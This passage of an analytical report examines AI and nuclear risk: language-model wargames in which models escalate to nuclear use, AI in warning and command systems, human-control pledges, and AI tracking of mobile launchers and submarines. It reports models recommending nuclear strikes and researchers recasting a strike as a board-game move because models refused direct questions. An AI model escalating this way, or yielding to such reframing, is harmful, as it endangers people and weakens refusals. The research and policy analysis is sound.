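Elbaum and Panter tried simpler methods in a version of Rivera's game, using a small model, Mistral-7B. They scored each action for escalation, from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack, and ran each version of the game ten times. Without these methods, the average score was 6.37.

| Change | Average score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
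| Add a short summary of research on escalation | Not stated | 8% |
| Ask the model to weigh its aims against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Halve the randomness setting | 3.96 | 38% |
| Cut the randomness almost to zero | 3.33 | 48% |
| Ask the model to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

The last of these changes added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800, and the model then took no nuclear actions. Without the change, it averaged 0.08 nuclear actions per country per game, or about six across the ten games. Tension still rose over the 14 days, but more slowly.

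Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict the use of language models in national security are premature, but ten games with one small model aren't enough evidence for that. They chose Mistral partly because its developer had done little to make it safe, which they thought made it a hard test. But a model with little safety training may also have the most room for improvement, so their prompt could have less effect on a more restrained one. Payne already required his models to judge the risk of miscalculation on every turn, and they still escalated to nuclear threats. Asking specifically for ways to de-escalate may work better, but he didn't test that.

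Reducing randomness makes a model stick more closely to its most likely answer, which helps only if that answer is safe. In the benchmark, Gemini was the most consistent model on escalation but also recommended nuclear use most often, at 1.9%.

The experiment also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their aims. A model that always recommended backing down would score very well but might encourage an invasion. A prompt also offers no protection if an officer who wants more aggressive options can delete it.

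### How much the simulations can show

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments. It recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers to the benchmark's escalation questions. In Payne's tournament, it was restrained until there was a deadline. In Touchent's game, it destroyed a defenceless country in at least 93% of runs. Each test offered different rewards, and its behaviour mostly followed them, so no single result should be taken as its real attitude to nuclear weapons.

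Describing the task as a game may greatly affect what models recommend. Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. People sacrifice pieces in chess without being violent, and a model that launches in a board game might decline to in a real crisis. This is only partly reassuring, because a planner who wanted an answer could also describe a real crisis as a game.

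Payne's comparison with human restraint is weak for a similar reason. He compares his models playing a game with leaders in real crises between great powers, none of whom has used nuclear weapons since 1945. The fair comparison would be with people playing the same game under the same deadlines and rewards, and some of them might well use nuclear weapons too. Jensen and colleagues left out human answers because experts disagree so much that the study would have needed a large and varied group. Without such a group, a rate of 8% or 23% could be higher or lower than the rate among the officials a model would advise.

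Fixed options distort the benchmark's results somewhat, though probably not enough to invalidate them. The benchmark offered one way to avoid escalation and four ways to escalate. When its designers added "None of the above" to a sample of prompts, models chose it in 19% of the escalation answers. Across all four subjects, most of the alternatives the models then proposed were close to a listed option. The exception was arms control, where models often proposed cooperating on conditions, which none of the options allowed.

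Small changes in wording can matter more than any of this. In Touchent's second experiment, telling Claude Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%, although the prompt was already in English. But in the benchmark, adding sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible strategic strike changed the rate of nuclear options by at most about eight percentage points. So it is hard to predict which changes will matter. League and Dawson's conclusion that nobody yet knows why AI players escalate still seems right.

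Developers have also released new models since these tests. These might be more careful, or they might be better at winning games that reward force.

### From a model's answer to a leader's order

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said that people will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. Even if they all keep that promise, a model could still affect the decision through the advice that reaches the leader. The size of that effect depends on a chain of events:

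added chance of a strike = chance that staff consult a model × chance that its advice reaches the leader × change in the leader's chance of ordering a strike

Suppose staff consult a model in half of all crises, its advice reaches the leader in 40% of those cases, and that advice makes a strike five percentage points more likely. This would add one strike per hundred crises. All three numbers are invented, and these experiments measure none of them. The third could be negative, since an adviser that recommended restraint might calm an angry leader.

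The best way to measure how much a model's advice changes people's decisions would be an experiment. Former officials and serving officers could face the same crisis, each randomly assigned advice from an aggressive model, a model told to look for ways to de-escalate, or human staff. If the groups' decisions barely differed, the models' behaviour in games would matter much less. Jensen and colleagues call for research on whether the models' tendencies change decisions, and for tests of the systems that organisations use, whose instructions, documents and tools may make them behave differently from the basic model.

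Such a study would need to include the staff who brief leaders. Automation bias might lead a tired officer to pass on a model's assessment unchecked, and the leader might never learn that it came from a model. The study should also test what a model's summaries leave out. In 2019, Trump might not have called off a strike on Iran without the estimate that it would kill 150 people. A model that left such an estimate out of a briefing could change a leader's decision without recommending anything.

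## Could AI in warning and command systems lead to a mistaken nuclear launch?

AI is more likely to cause a mistaken nuclear launch by misleading people than by firing missiles itself. No government has publicly given software the decision to launch, and at least six of the nine nuclear-armed states (seven by some counts) have promised to leave that decision to people. Those promises do little to limit software that shapes what a leader sees during an alert. AI could also prevent some false alarms, so its overall effect on the danger is uncertain and depends heavily on whether officers keep doubting the alarms that remain.

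### From the sensor to the missile

NC3, the network that warns of a nuclear attack and carries launch orders, works in roughly five stages.

| Stage | What happens | What AI could do |
|---|---|---|
| Sensors | Satellites look for the heat of a launch, and radars track objects in flight | Filter out false tracks and spot faulty equipment |
| Assessment | Officers judge whether the signals mean an attack | Compare a signal with past launches and with other intelligence |
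| Advice | Commanders brief the leader on the attack and the possible responses | Summarise the situation, and draft or rank the options |
| Order | The leader decides, and staff verify and transmit the order | Protect the communication links from hackers or, at the extreme, issue the order |
| Delivery | Crews launch the missiles or fly the bombers | Plan routes and adjust targets |

Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, explains in the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) that leaders may sometimes have days or weeks to decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Under launch-on-warning, which means firing before the enemy's missiles land, they may have only minutes.

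People at later stages can still catch a sensor's mistake. An officer who doubts one radar can check another, but a president with a one-page summary and ten minutes can't check the evidence behind it. Software that writes the summary could therefore do more harm than software that steers the missile. Kimball (2026), the director of the Arms Control Association, also warns in the speech *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* that algorithms might draw up the list of responses from which a leader chooses.

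### What is known about its use in 2026

Most of the public evidence concerns the United States. In their June 2026 review, *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, Scharre and Depp judged that nuclear AI was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. But they added that work on nuclear systems, such as the cybersecurity of NC3, hadn't stopped.

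Other accounts suggest faster progress. Richard Correll, who heads US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, told Congress in March that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helps interpret large streams of data. The New Republic examined government documents, contracts and commanders' statements, and concluded that the kind of AI used in the war with Iran was coming to the nuclear arsenal. These accounts are compatible with Scharre and Depp's, because a command can use AI for much of its data analysis before anyone puts it into the warning system, and a low priority at the Pentagon can still involve a lot of money.

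Two projects give a better idea of what the military wants. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes software that Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 for the US Space Force to judge whether an object is likely to be a missile from its speed, shape and altitude. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. The first project belongs to the sensor stage, and the second is closer to assessment. This fits the Federation of American Scientists' expectation that AI will enter early-warning sensors and decision-support tools first (*Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration*).

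Much less is known about the other nuclear powers. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House under President Biden, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that each country closely guards how it is integrating AI into its armed forces. According to ETV Bharat's *New UN Initiative Will Aim To Tackle The Military Uses Of AI* (2026), Robin Geiss, head of the UN's disarmament research institute, told reporters in October that AI was creeping into early warning and reconnaissance. He also said it was hard to say at which point people were really losing control.

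### The moon over Thule, and Stanislav Petrov

Warning systems gave false alarms long before modern AI. On 5 October 1960, a new American radar at Thule, in Greenland, reported a large missile attack. Its signals had bounced off the rising moon, and the designers hadn't allowed for echoes from so far away. At NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, the Canadian deputy commander, Roy Slemon, asked where the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was. Khrushchev was at the United Nations in New York, and the officers doubted that the Soviet Union would attack North America while he was there.

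Slemon's question about where Khrushchev was staying mattered because the radar couldn't provide that information. A computer that processed only radar echoes would not have taken it into account.

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided it was a computer error and didn't report an attack to his superiors. The system had shown only five missiles, and Petrov thought a real American attack would involve many more. He also knew that the satellites were new and unreliable, and ground radar showed nothing. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) points out that if he had reported an attack, the Soviet leadership might have ordered retaliation at once.

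Petrov's decision shows the value of an officer who distrusts his equipment, but it was also a guess. If the United States had opened a war with five missiles, perhaps to destroy the Soviet command, the same reasoning would have led him to dismiss a real attack. Two good decisions also don't show that most officers would have made them. It is unclear how close either alarm came to causing a war, since other people would still have had to believe it and order a launch.

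### How likely is an alarm to be real?

Slemon and Petrov both weighed an alarm against how likely an attack had seemed beforehand. Bayes' theorem does this with numbers:

chance that an alarm is real = (p × d) ÷ (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the chance that an attack begins in a given hour (the prior), d is the chance that the detector notices an attack, and f is the chance of a false alarm in an hour without an attack.

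Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and gives one false alarm per 100,000 hours, or about one every 11 years. In quiet times, the chance of an attack might be 1 in 10 million per hour. Ten million such hours would include about one attack and 100 false alarms, so an alarm would be about 1% likely to be real. In a severe crisis, that chance might rise to 1 in 1,000 per hour. In that case, 100,000 such hours would include about 100 attacks and one false alarm, so an alarm would be about 99% likely to be real.

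| Chance of an attack per hour | One false alarm per 100,000 hours | One per million hours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 million | 1% real | 9% real |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% real | 91% real |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99% real | 99.9% real |

All these rates are invented, and the last row describes an extremely dangerous situation. If the chance of an attack stayed at 1 in 1,000 per hour for thirteen days, the length of the Cuban missile crisis, an attack would be about 27% likely. The middle row implies about 0.3% over the same period. The false alarm rate might also rise in a crisis, when there are more exercises and test launches to misread.

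The equipment is identical in all three rows of each column, but the probability that an alarm is real varies widely. A wrong estimate of the chance of an attack before the alarm can therefore be as dangerous as a bad sensor. A leader who believes that this chance is 1 in 1,000, when it is really 1 in 10 million, will be 99% sure that an alarm is real when it is almost certainly false.

Software can distort beliefs about how likely an attack is long before any alarm sounds. The Soviet Union used a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, Soviet officials gave it selective data that tended to confirm their belief in American aggression. The program's bias contributed to a scare in late 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise called Able Archer. VRYAN was crude by today's standards,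 but a modern model that learns from one-sided intelligence could produce the same error with a much more persuasive explanation.

A second sensor helps a great deal if it fails for different reasons than the first. Suppose a radar confirms 95% of real attacks and 1% of false alarms. In quiet times, its confirmation would raise the chance that the first alarm was real from about 1% to 48%. If the radar detected nothing, the chance would fall to about 0.05%. But if one AI program interprets both sensors, a single flaw may affect both results, and their agreement will be much weaker evidence of an attack. Shanahan, whom Kimball quotes, warns that combining many sources with AI may create "false confidence" in the information that reaches leaders.

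### Fewer false alarms, more trust

In the example, software that cuts false alarms tenfold raises the chance that an alarm in quiet times is real from 1% to 9%. Officers should then trust an alarm more, but ten out of eleven would still be false.

Officers might trust an AI warning system far more than its accuracy justifies. An officer who has served for twenty years without a false alarm has little practice in recognising one. The remaining false alarms may also be the hardest to recognise. Good software would quickly rule out a radar echo from the moon, so a false alarm that got through would probably look a lot like an attack. Automation bias would then make people less likely to question it.

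Whether the software makes a mistaken launch less likely depends on both factors:

mistaken launches = false alarms × chance that people launch because of a false alarm

A warning system that gives one false alarm per 100,000 hours would give about nine in a century. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a launch, the total risk is about 0.9% per century. Better software might cut the number of false alarms to about one per century, but if people trusted the system so much that each false alarm had a 1 in 50 chance of causing a launch, the risk would double to about 1.8%. In general, a tenfold cut in false alarms lowers the risk only if the chance that each one causes a launch rises less than tenfold.

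Nobody has published figures on how often officers reject false alarms, and they would be hard to collect because alarms outside exercises are so rare. Governments could estimate the rate by putting realistic false alarms into exercises and counting how many officers reject them. They would have to run the exercises with and without the new software, and not tell the officers in advance which alarms were false.

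### Perimeter and proposals for a "dead hand"

The Soviet Union came closest to automating a nuclear launch. Its Perimeter system, also called Dead Hand, was meant to guarantee retaliation even if an attack killed the country's leaders. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, once somebody switched Perimeter on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to detect signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them and then couldn't reach the leadership, it gave launch authority to a lower-ranking officer in a protected bunker.

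So a person still made the last decision, although that person would have had very little information and strong reason to think that Moscow had been destroyed. The system also required evidence of an actual explosion, so a radar echo from the moon couldn't have triggered it. An accidental explosion on Soviet soil might have, if it had happened during a communications failure.

Perimeter may have made a mistaken launch less likely in one respect. A leader who trusts that retaliation will follow has less reason to fire on a warning alone, and can wait to see whether anything explodes. This benefit depends on keeping its launch conditions strict, because a system that launched on warning would remove the leader's chance to wait.

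Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin proposed something similar for the United States in their 2019 article *America Needs a "Dead Hand"*. They argued that hypersonic weapons and stealthy nuclear cruise missiles leave too little time to respond, so America might need "an automated strategic response system based on artificial intelligence". Few experts agree, and even Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, who argue that AI can strengthen nuclear stability, want a human in the loop for every decision about targeting or using nuclear weapons. The United States also keeps submarines with nuclear missiles at sea, and they can retaliate after an attack without such a system.

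### Would an automated threat work better?

A government might automate its weapons to frighten an opponent. A human leader may not carry out a threat that would lead to his own country's destruction, but a computer will carry it out unless somebody has programmed it to hold back. Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automation makes a nuclear threat more convincing.

In one experiment, people in Britain imagined that Russia had invaded Estonia, a NATO member, in 2030. In the scenario they read first, Vladimir Putin gave NATO only a vague warning not to use missiles or strike aircraft against his forces. They then read a new scenario in which he explicitly threatened to respond with at least one nuclear weapon. In some versions of this threat, Putin kept control of the launch decision, and in others an AI system would launch automatically if Russian sensors detected a NATO attack.

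The researchers tested 800 members of the public in September 2023, about 1,060 more in February 2024 and 117 members of Parliament in October 2024. These are the differences between the automated threat and the one that Putin controlled:

| Effect of automating the threat | Public, first study | Members of Parliament |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | About 12 points higher | 0.6 points higher, not significant |
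| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | About 13 points higher | 1.6 points higher, not significant |
| Willingness to defy Putin | Strong opposition rose from 10.9% to 20% | Support fell by about 9 points |

The first study's wording may have exaggerated the effect, because participants read that a computer "rather than Putin" would make the final decision. When the second study left this out, the public still found the automated threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

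The politicians' answers are harder to explain. They thought a nuclear attack was about equally likely whether people or a computer controlled the weapons, but they were less willing to defy the automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less certain of their estimates, since nobody can bargain with a computer, or that they thought the public would more easily forgive them for backing down. The sample included only 117 politicians, so the nine-point difference comes from about ten people.

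The temptation to automate therefore looks modest. The experiment also made the threat more believable than it might be in a real crisis, because participants learned that British and American intelligence had confirmed the system was switched on. A software setting is hard for an opponent to see, as was the case with the autonomous weapons in RAND's wargame.

The country making such a threat would also risk starting a nuclear war by mistake. If its sensors gave one false alarm per 100,000 hours, as in the earlier example, and every alarm caused a launch, the chance of this would be about 4% over six months of leaving the system on. Cutting false alarms tenfold would reduce it to about 0.4%, which is still very high for a threat that might not work.

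### Do the promises cover what a leader sees?

The Biden administration made the first official promise of this kind by any of the five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. Chris McGuire, who suggested the idea at the White House in 2021, told ChinaTalk that defence officials thought it odd because they couldn't see why anyone would let AI make nuclear decisions. Britain and France made similar promises later in 2022.

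On 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Vaddi wouldn't call this an agreement, since it was the same sentence in each government's account of a meeting. Russia described its position in a report for the 2026 conference on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. India gave its position in an October 2026 statement to a UN committee, according to The Tribune's *India says decision to use nuclear weapons must stay with humans*.

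| Country | What it promised or affirmed | Does it cover advice to the leader? |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A human in the loop for "informing and executing" the president's decisions | Yes, for critical actions |
| Britain and France | Human control and involvement in actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions | Yes, for critical actions |
| China | Human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No |
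| Russia | Human judgement plays "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | Unclear |
| India | Humans should take the decision to use nuclear weapons | No |

Suppose an AI program wrongly rates a harmless rocket launch as a probable attack. An officer glances at the assessment and passes it on, and the president orders a nuclear launch. This wouldn't break the joint promise by China and the United States, because a person made the decision. It might not break the broader American, British or French promises either, because a human was involved in informing the president and none of the three governments has said publicly how much checking that human must do.

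The word "informing" is still useful because it gives officials a reason to ask who checked an assessment, which the narrower wording doesn't. But a person in the loop may have little real control. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI might speed up a crisis so much that people have to rely on it to keep up.

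McGuire calls the idea of keeping AI out of NC3 altogether "profoundly wrong", because he expects AI to be very useful for early warning. He thinks the president's decision is what needs protecting. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* calls the statement by Biden and Xi "low-hanging fruit", since leaders were never likely to let a machine decide to start a nuclear war. Both views suggest that governments have made the promise that was easiest for them to make.

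Most UN members want human control over more than the final launch order. In its resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (1 December 2025), the UN General Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI. It also urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies saying how they would ensure this. The demand covers sensors and assessments, although the Assembly can't force governments to comply.

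The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea among those against. No nuclear weapons state voted in favour, according to RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. The United States had also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which a UN committee approved by 166 votes to 5 in November 2025, according to Klare's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (2025). The US delegation said the broader text could lead to "centralized control over a critical technology". That objection may help explain why the United States voted against a principle close to its own policy.

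In December 2026, 75 countries at a conference on the treaty banning nuclear weapons again called for full human control, according to a Telugu-language report from ETV Bharat. None of the nine nuclear-armed states attended.

### How AI could make a mistake less likely

The best argument for AI in warning systems is that machines and tired people already made dangerous mistakes without it. Software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, as Agahi explains, or detect when strange readings came from a broken sensor. Either check could give an officer a reason to doubt an alarm. Faster analysis could also give the leader more time to think, unless commanders used the time saved to demand a quicker decision.

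That condition may not hold. Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, told the Senate in 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making", though AI would remain subordinate to people. The Heritage Foundation's *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* quotes both Cotton and Shanahan, who thinks the risks would probably outweigh the benefits if AI greatly shortened decision times or reduced human involvement in a launch.

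AI is better suited to detecting missile launches than to judging what they mean, because engineers have plenty of data on launches but none on a full-scale nuclear attack. A model may identify a missile correctly but fail to distinguish a test or a conventional strike from the start of a nuclear war. It could take account of political news, such as a leader's visit to New York, if somebody supplied it. But language models gave inconsistent advice in simulated crises, so their interpretation of such news deserves caution.

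The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, wants every nuclear-armed country to carry out fail-safe reviews that take account of AI. These are regular, independent examinations of whether anyone could use nuclear weapons by accident, through a misunderstanding or without authority. Reviewers could traditionally assume that a system behaves largely as its designers intended and that tests can show whether it works. The organisation warns that both assumptions may fail for AI. A review could also go out of date quickly if engineers kept changing the model.

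Such reviews could still find simple problems, such as two supposedly separate warnings that depend on the same software. A government can also begin a review without waiting for a treaty. Their main weakness is secrecy, because other countries would have to take the results largely on trust.

Kimball proposes firmer limits, which he calls "firebreaks". Governments would keep AI that assists with early warning physically disconnected from launch authority, and wouldn't use AI to select targets for nuclear war plans. Disconnection would help prevent an automatic launch, but it isn't complete protection. The Stuxnet cyberattack damaged Iran's nuclear programme even though the computers at Natanz weren't connected to the internet. A disconnected warning system could also mislead the officer who reads its screen.

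Kimball also wants nuclear-armed states to give up plans for prompt retaliation. Giving them up would probably do more to prevent a mistaken launch than any rule about software, since a leader who can wait an hour will usually find out whether the missiles were real. But a government will agree to wait only if it believes enough of its weapons would survive a first attack.

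## Could fear of a rival's AI make a first strike more likely?

Fear of a rival's AI could probably raise the chance of a first strike, though a launch ordered in panic or by mistake seems more likely than a planned attack. No country can now find and destroy all of a major rival's nuclear weapons, and the evidence from 2026 suggests that AI won't make this possible soon. But a government that expects to lose its weapons may keep them ready to fire within minutes, or let more officers launch them, even if its fear is mistaken. Some strategists also want countries to threaten to sabotage each other's most advanced AI projects. Such threats might slow a dangerous race, but they could also start a war.

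### Why going first doesn't pay

Deterrence between nuclear powers rests on second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and retaliate in kind. If either Cold War superpower had attacked, it could have expected the other to destroy it in return, as Goldstein and Salib explain in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI* (2025).

Silos stay in one place, and modern warheads are accurate enough to hit them. Nuclear powers therefore put missiles on submarines and on launchers that move by road or rail, according to *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (Geist and Lohn, 2018), an early RAND study of the subject. Russia and China rely heavily on land-based mobile launchers, which the United States, Britain and France do not have.

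A rough rule shows how much survival matters. A leader who cared only about deaths in his own country would strike first if

chance that the enemy is about to attack > deaths if he strikes first ÷ deaths if the enemy does

Suppose a leader wants only to minimize deaths among his own people, and 100 million of them would die if the enemy struck first. If the enemy's surviving weapons could still kill 95 million after he attacked, striking first would make sense only if he were more than 95% sure that an attack was coming. If he could destroy enough of the enemy's weapons to cut the deaths to 20 million, he would need to be just over 20% sure. Real leaders have other reasons to hold back, including the deaths they would cause abroad, but better ways of finding weapons lower the threshold.

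### How AI could help to find them

A mobile launcher is hard to hit because it keeps moving between sightings. At 40 kilometres an hour, after 30 minutes it could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it was last seen, an area of about 1,260 square kilometres if it can drive in any direction. After five minutes, the area is about 35 square kilometres.

AI could shorten the gaps between sightings of a mobile missile launcher. Radar satellites can image the ground through cloud and darkness, ordinary cameras give sharper pictures in good weather, and antennas pick up the crew's radio signals. Software can compare all this data, rule out other vehicles such as timber lorries, and predict which roads the launcher might take. At sea, it can search underwater recordings for the faint sound of a submarine among the noise of waves and merchant ships.

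This surveillance tracks weapons rather than citizens, and it requires no data on anyone's name or opinions. The danger is what a government might do once it knows where its enemy's missiles are.

In the late 1980s, an American research project called SAPE tried to use AI to turn reconnaissance data into plans for bombers to attack Soviet mobile missile launchers. DSIAC's *Deep in the Pentagon, a Secret AI Program* relays a press report that the US military was spending more on AI to anticipate missile launches and track mobile launchers in North Korea and elsewhere. Geist and Lohn point out that Russia and China worry about such work even when it targets a smaller country, because the same methods might later work against them.

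### A hundred launchers

Suppose a country has 100 mobile launchers, and an attacker has the same chance of finding and destroying each one. If the results are independent,

chance that none survives = (chance of destroying each launcher)¹⁰⁰

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average number that survive | Chance that none survives |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 1 in 38,000 |
| 95% | 5 | 1 in 170 |
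| 99% | 1 | 37% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% |

A 90% success rate would leave about ten nuclear missiles available for retaliation, even though it would be excellent in most military operations. An attacker would have to both find and destroy the launchers, so finding 95% of them and destroying 95% of those found would eliminate only about 90% of the total.

The shots probably wouldn't succeed or fail independently, because one tracking network would guide them all. Suppose the network works on nine days out of ten and lets the attacker destroy each launcher with 99% probability. On the tenth day the defender jams it, and the rate falls to 9%. The average is still 90%, but the chance that no launcher survives is now about 33%, instead of 1 in 38,000. There is also a 10% chance that about 91 survive. A cautious defender would therefore worry about losing every launcher, even though a cautious attacker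 would worry that most would survive.

Decoys help the defender. If a country adds 300 convincing decoys to its 100 real launchers, an attacker with 200 weapons can attack only half of the targets it sees. About 50 real launchers would not be attacked, and about five of those attacked would survive.

Movement also increases the number of warheads an attacker needs. Geist and Lohn describe a RAND model in which covering a single launcher took three large warheads, or five smaller ones, from a submarine missile with a ten-minute flight time, even though the attacker knew the launcher's location when the missile was fired. A hundred launchers would require 300 to 500 warheads. Nuclear cruise missiles fired from nearby could cover a launcher with one or two warheads, and even conventional weapons might work if their flight time were only a few minutes. Better software therefore matters much more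 if the attacker can also base missiles near the launchers. Geist and Lohn suggest verifiable agreements to keep such weapons at a distance.

The defender can attack the software as well. Some of the AI researchers at RAND's 2017 workshops expected armies to be able to fool image-recognition programs for years, by changing what the sensors detect or corrupting the training data. A government that trusts these methods has less to fear from a rival's AI. But jamming a rival's satellites in a crisis could look like the start of an attack.

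Surprise, however, would help the attacker. Launchers parked together at a known base are much easier to destroy than dispersed ones, and Russia and China can disperse theirs when tension rises. The example therefore probably understates an attacker's chances in a surprise strike and overstates them in a strike that follows weeks of threats.

### Iran's launchers and the transparent ocean

In the 2026 war with Iran, the United States and Israel had a chance to hunt mobile launchers with modern AI, including Maven. After more than a month and thousands of strikes, American intelligence estimated that about half of Iran's launchers were intact, according to a CNN report cited in Ynet's *US intelligence*. Israeli officials thought that about 25% were still usable, not counting launchers buried underground.

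By May, the American estimate had risen. The New Arab's *Despite Trump's claims, US intelligence says Iran retains 70% of missile arsenal* relays a New York Times report that Iran had kept about 70% of its mobile launchers. Part of the rise may reflect launchers that Iranian crews had dug out, since the Times report, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), says Iran had regained access to most of its missile sites. Two sources told CNN, in a report republished by KQ2, that Iran had made the launchers hard to track by moving them after firing.

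Destroying between 30% and 75% of the launchers over weeks falls far short of destroying 99% within minutes. Iran's launchers weren't nuclear, though, and the attackers used conventional weapons, which do much less damage to tunnels than nuclear weapons and are more likely to miss. On the other hand, Russia and China have far more territory in which to hide launchers and could shoot back at the drones and satellites. The war is good evidence that AI hasn't solved the problem, but weaker evidence about a sudden nuclear attack.

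Submarines look safer still. In *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), Eli Sanchez examined quantum sensors, satellites, advanced acoustics and AI, and found that the only combination that improves detection is AI with passive sonar, which listens for submarines without sending out sound. He calls the gains evolutionary and thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades.

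Others have been much more worried. ANU National Security College's *Transparent Oceans?* (2020) warned that the task of keeping such submarines hidden "may be insuperable". An article from City St George's, University of London, describes how internet cables on the seabed could serve as giant microphones, with cheap robot ships investigating what they detect. Asia Times reports a forecast that the oceans could become transparent in the mid-2030s. It also cites Chinese articles claiming that a sensor network could cut the survival rate of enemy submarines to 5%. Two RUSI analysts it cites doubt this, because such a network would need many layers of connected sensors and, presumably, a lot of data on how each submarine sounds.

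A rival could threaten missile submarines without being able to track them across the whole ocean. Chinese and Russian missile submarines patrol close to home, in places such as the South China Sea and the Barents Sea. Stefanick (2025) argues that they therefore can't rely on a long search to protect them, so their own ships and aircraft have to make it dangerous to hunt them there. Horowitz (2026), in testimony to a US congressional commission, says that China could also build a dense network of underwater sensors in its nearby seas, which would complicate Western naval operations there.

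Pimpale (2026) makes the best case against Sanchez in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*. He argues that disarming a major power has been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If a nuclear missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender can't keep up. But a country far ahead in AI might automate the engineering and office work behind its weapons and cut the price of an interceptor to $100,000. He thinks that by the mid-2030s such a country could afford radar and laser satellites to spot submarines, underwater drones to follow them, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit.

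Cheaper satellites would cover more ocean, but they wouldn't make a submarine's faint wake easier to see. The lasers also need clear weather and reach down only about 200 metres. The underwater drones are more worrying, because a drone that finds a submarine near its port might stay with it. Pimpale's argument also requires a large AI lead that lasts for years while rivals fail to respond. According to Rodriguez (2026), the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani have concluded that AI probably won't end nuclear deterrence. AI may change a great deal over the decades Sanchez's forecast covers, so the forecast deserves less confidence for 2045 than for 2030.

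### Stopping missiles "left of launch"

"Left of launch" means stopping a missile before it fires, a term that comes from the left-to-right timeline military planners use. An attacker could bomb the launcher, jam the radio link that carries the launch order, or plant faulty parts or malicious software years in advance.

In January 2025, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to develop "capabilities to defeat missile attacks prior to launch". The White House order, *The Iron Dome for America*, began the project now called Golden Dome. It also calls for a "custody layer" of satellites, which an analyst quoted by DefenseScoop says would track enemy missiles continuously and help to defeat them before launch. The order doesn't mention AI, but people alone could hardly follow hundreds of moving launchers in a constant stream of satellite data.

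American policy was previously to defend the homeland against missiles launched by small hostile states or by accident. The new order also covers "peer" and "near-peer" adversaries, which in practice means Russia and China. It also commits the United States to guaranteeing its own second strike.

Russia and China objected within months. In a May 2025 statement published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they condemned left-of-launch plans, long-range "kill chains" and missiles based near other nuclear powers. They described a strategy of striking first, then using missile defences against a "radically weakened retaliatory strike". They condemned Golden Dome again in May 2026, according to Reuters' *Russia and China scold the United States over 'Golden Dome' plans* (2026).

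The launcher example shows why the combination of a first strike and missile defenses alarms them. If an attacker destroys each launcher with 90% probability and then shoots down 90% of the missiles that survive, each launcher has a 1% chance of getting a missile through. The chance that nothing gets through is then 37%, compared with 1 in 38,000 for the strike or the defenses alone. The calculation assumes one warhead per launcher and no decoys, which overstates the attacker's chances.

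Hacking creates a different problem, because a government that finds malicious software in its launch network can't tell whether it is there to spy or to disable the missiles, or how much more remains hidden. The attacker can't offer much reassurance, because revealing what the software does would let the government remove it. In a crisis, a small discovery could therefore seem like the start of a disarming attack.

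### What a frightened government might do

Geist and Lohn thought that finding every launcher would remain very hard, but they argued that a tracking system "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". A government has four main ways to respond, and each protects its weapons at the price of some new danger:

- It can adopt launch on warning. A false alarm could then start a nuclear war.
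- It can disperse its launchers and send more submarines to sea. This makes them harder to hit, but a rival may take it for preparation to attack.
- It can delegate authority, so that officers can launch if the leaders are dead or out of contact. More people could then make a fatal mistake.
- It can build more weapons. With 200 launchers instead of 100, an attacker with a 99% success rate has a 13% chance of destroying them all, down from 37%. But the rival may build more weapons in reply.

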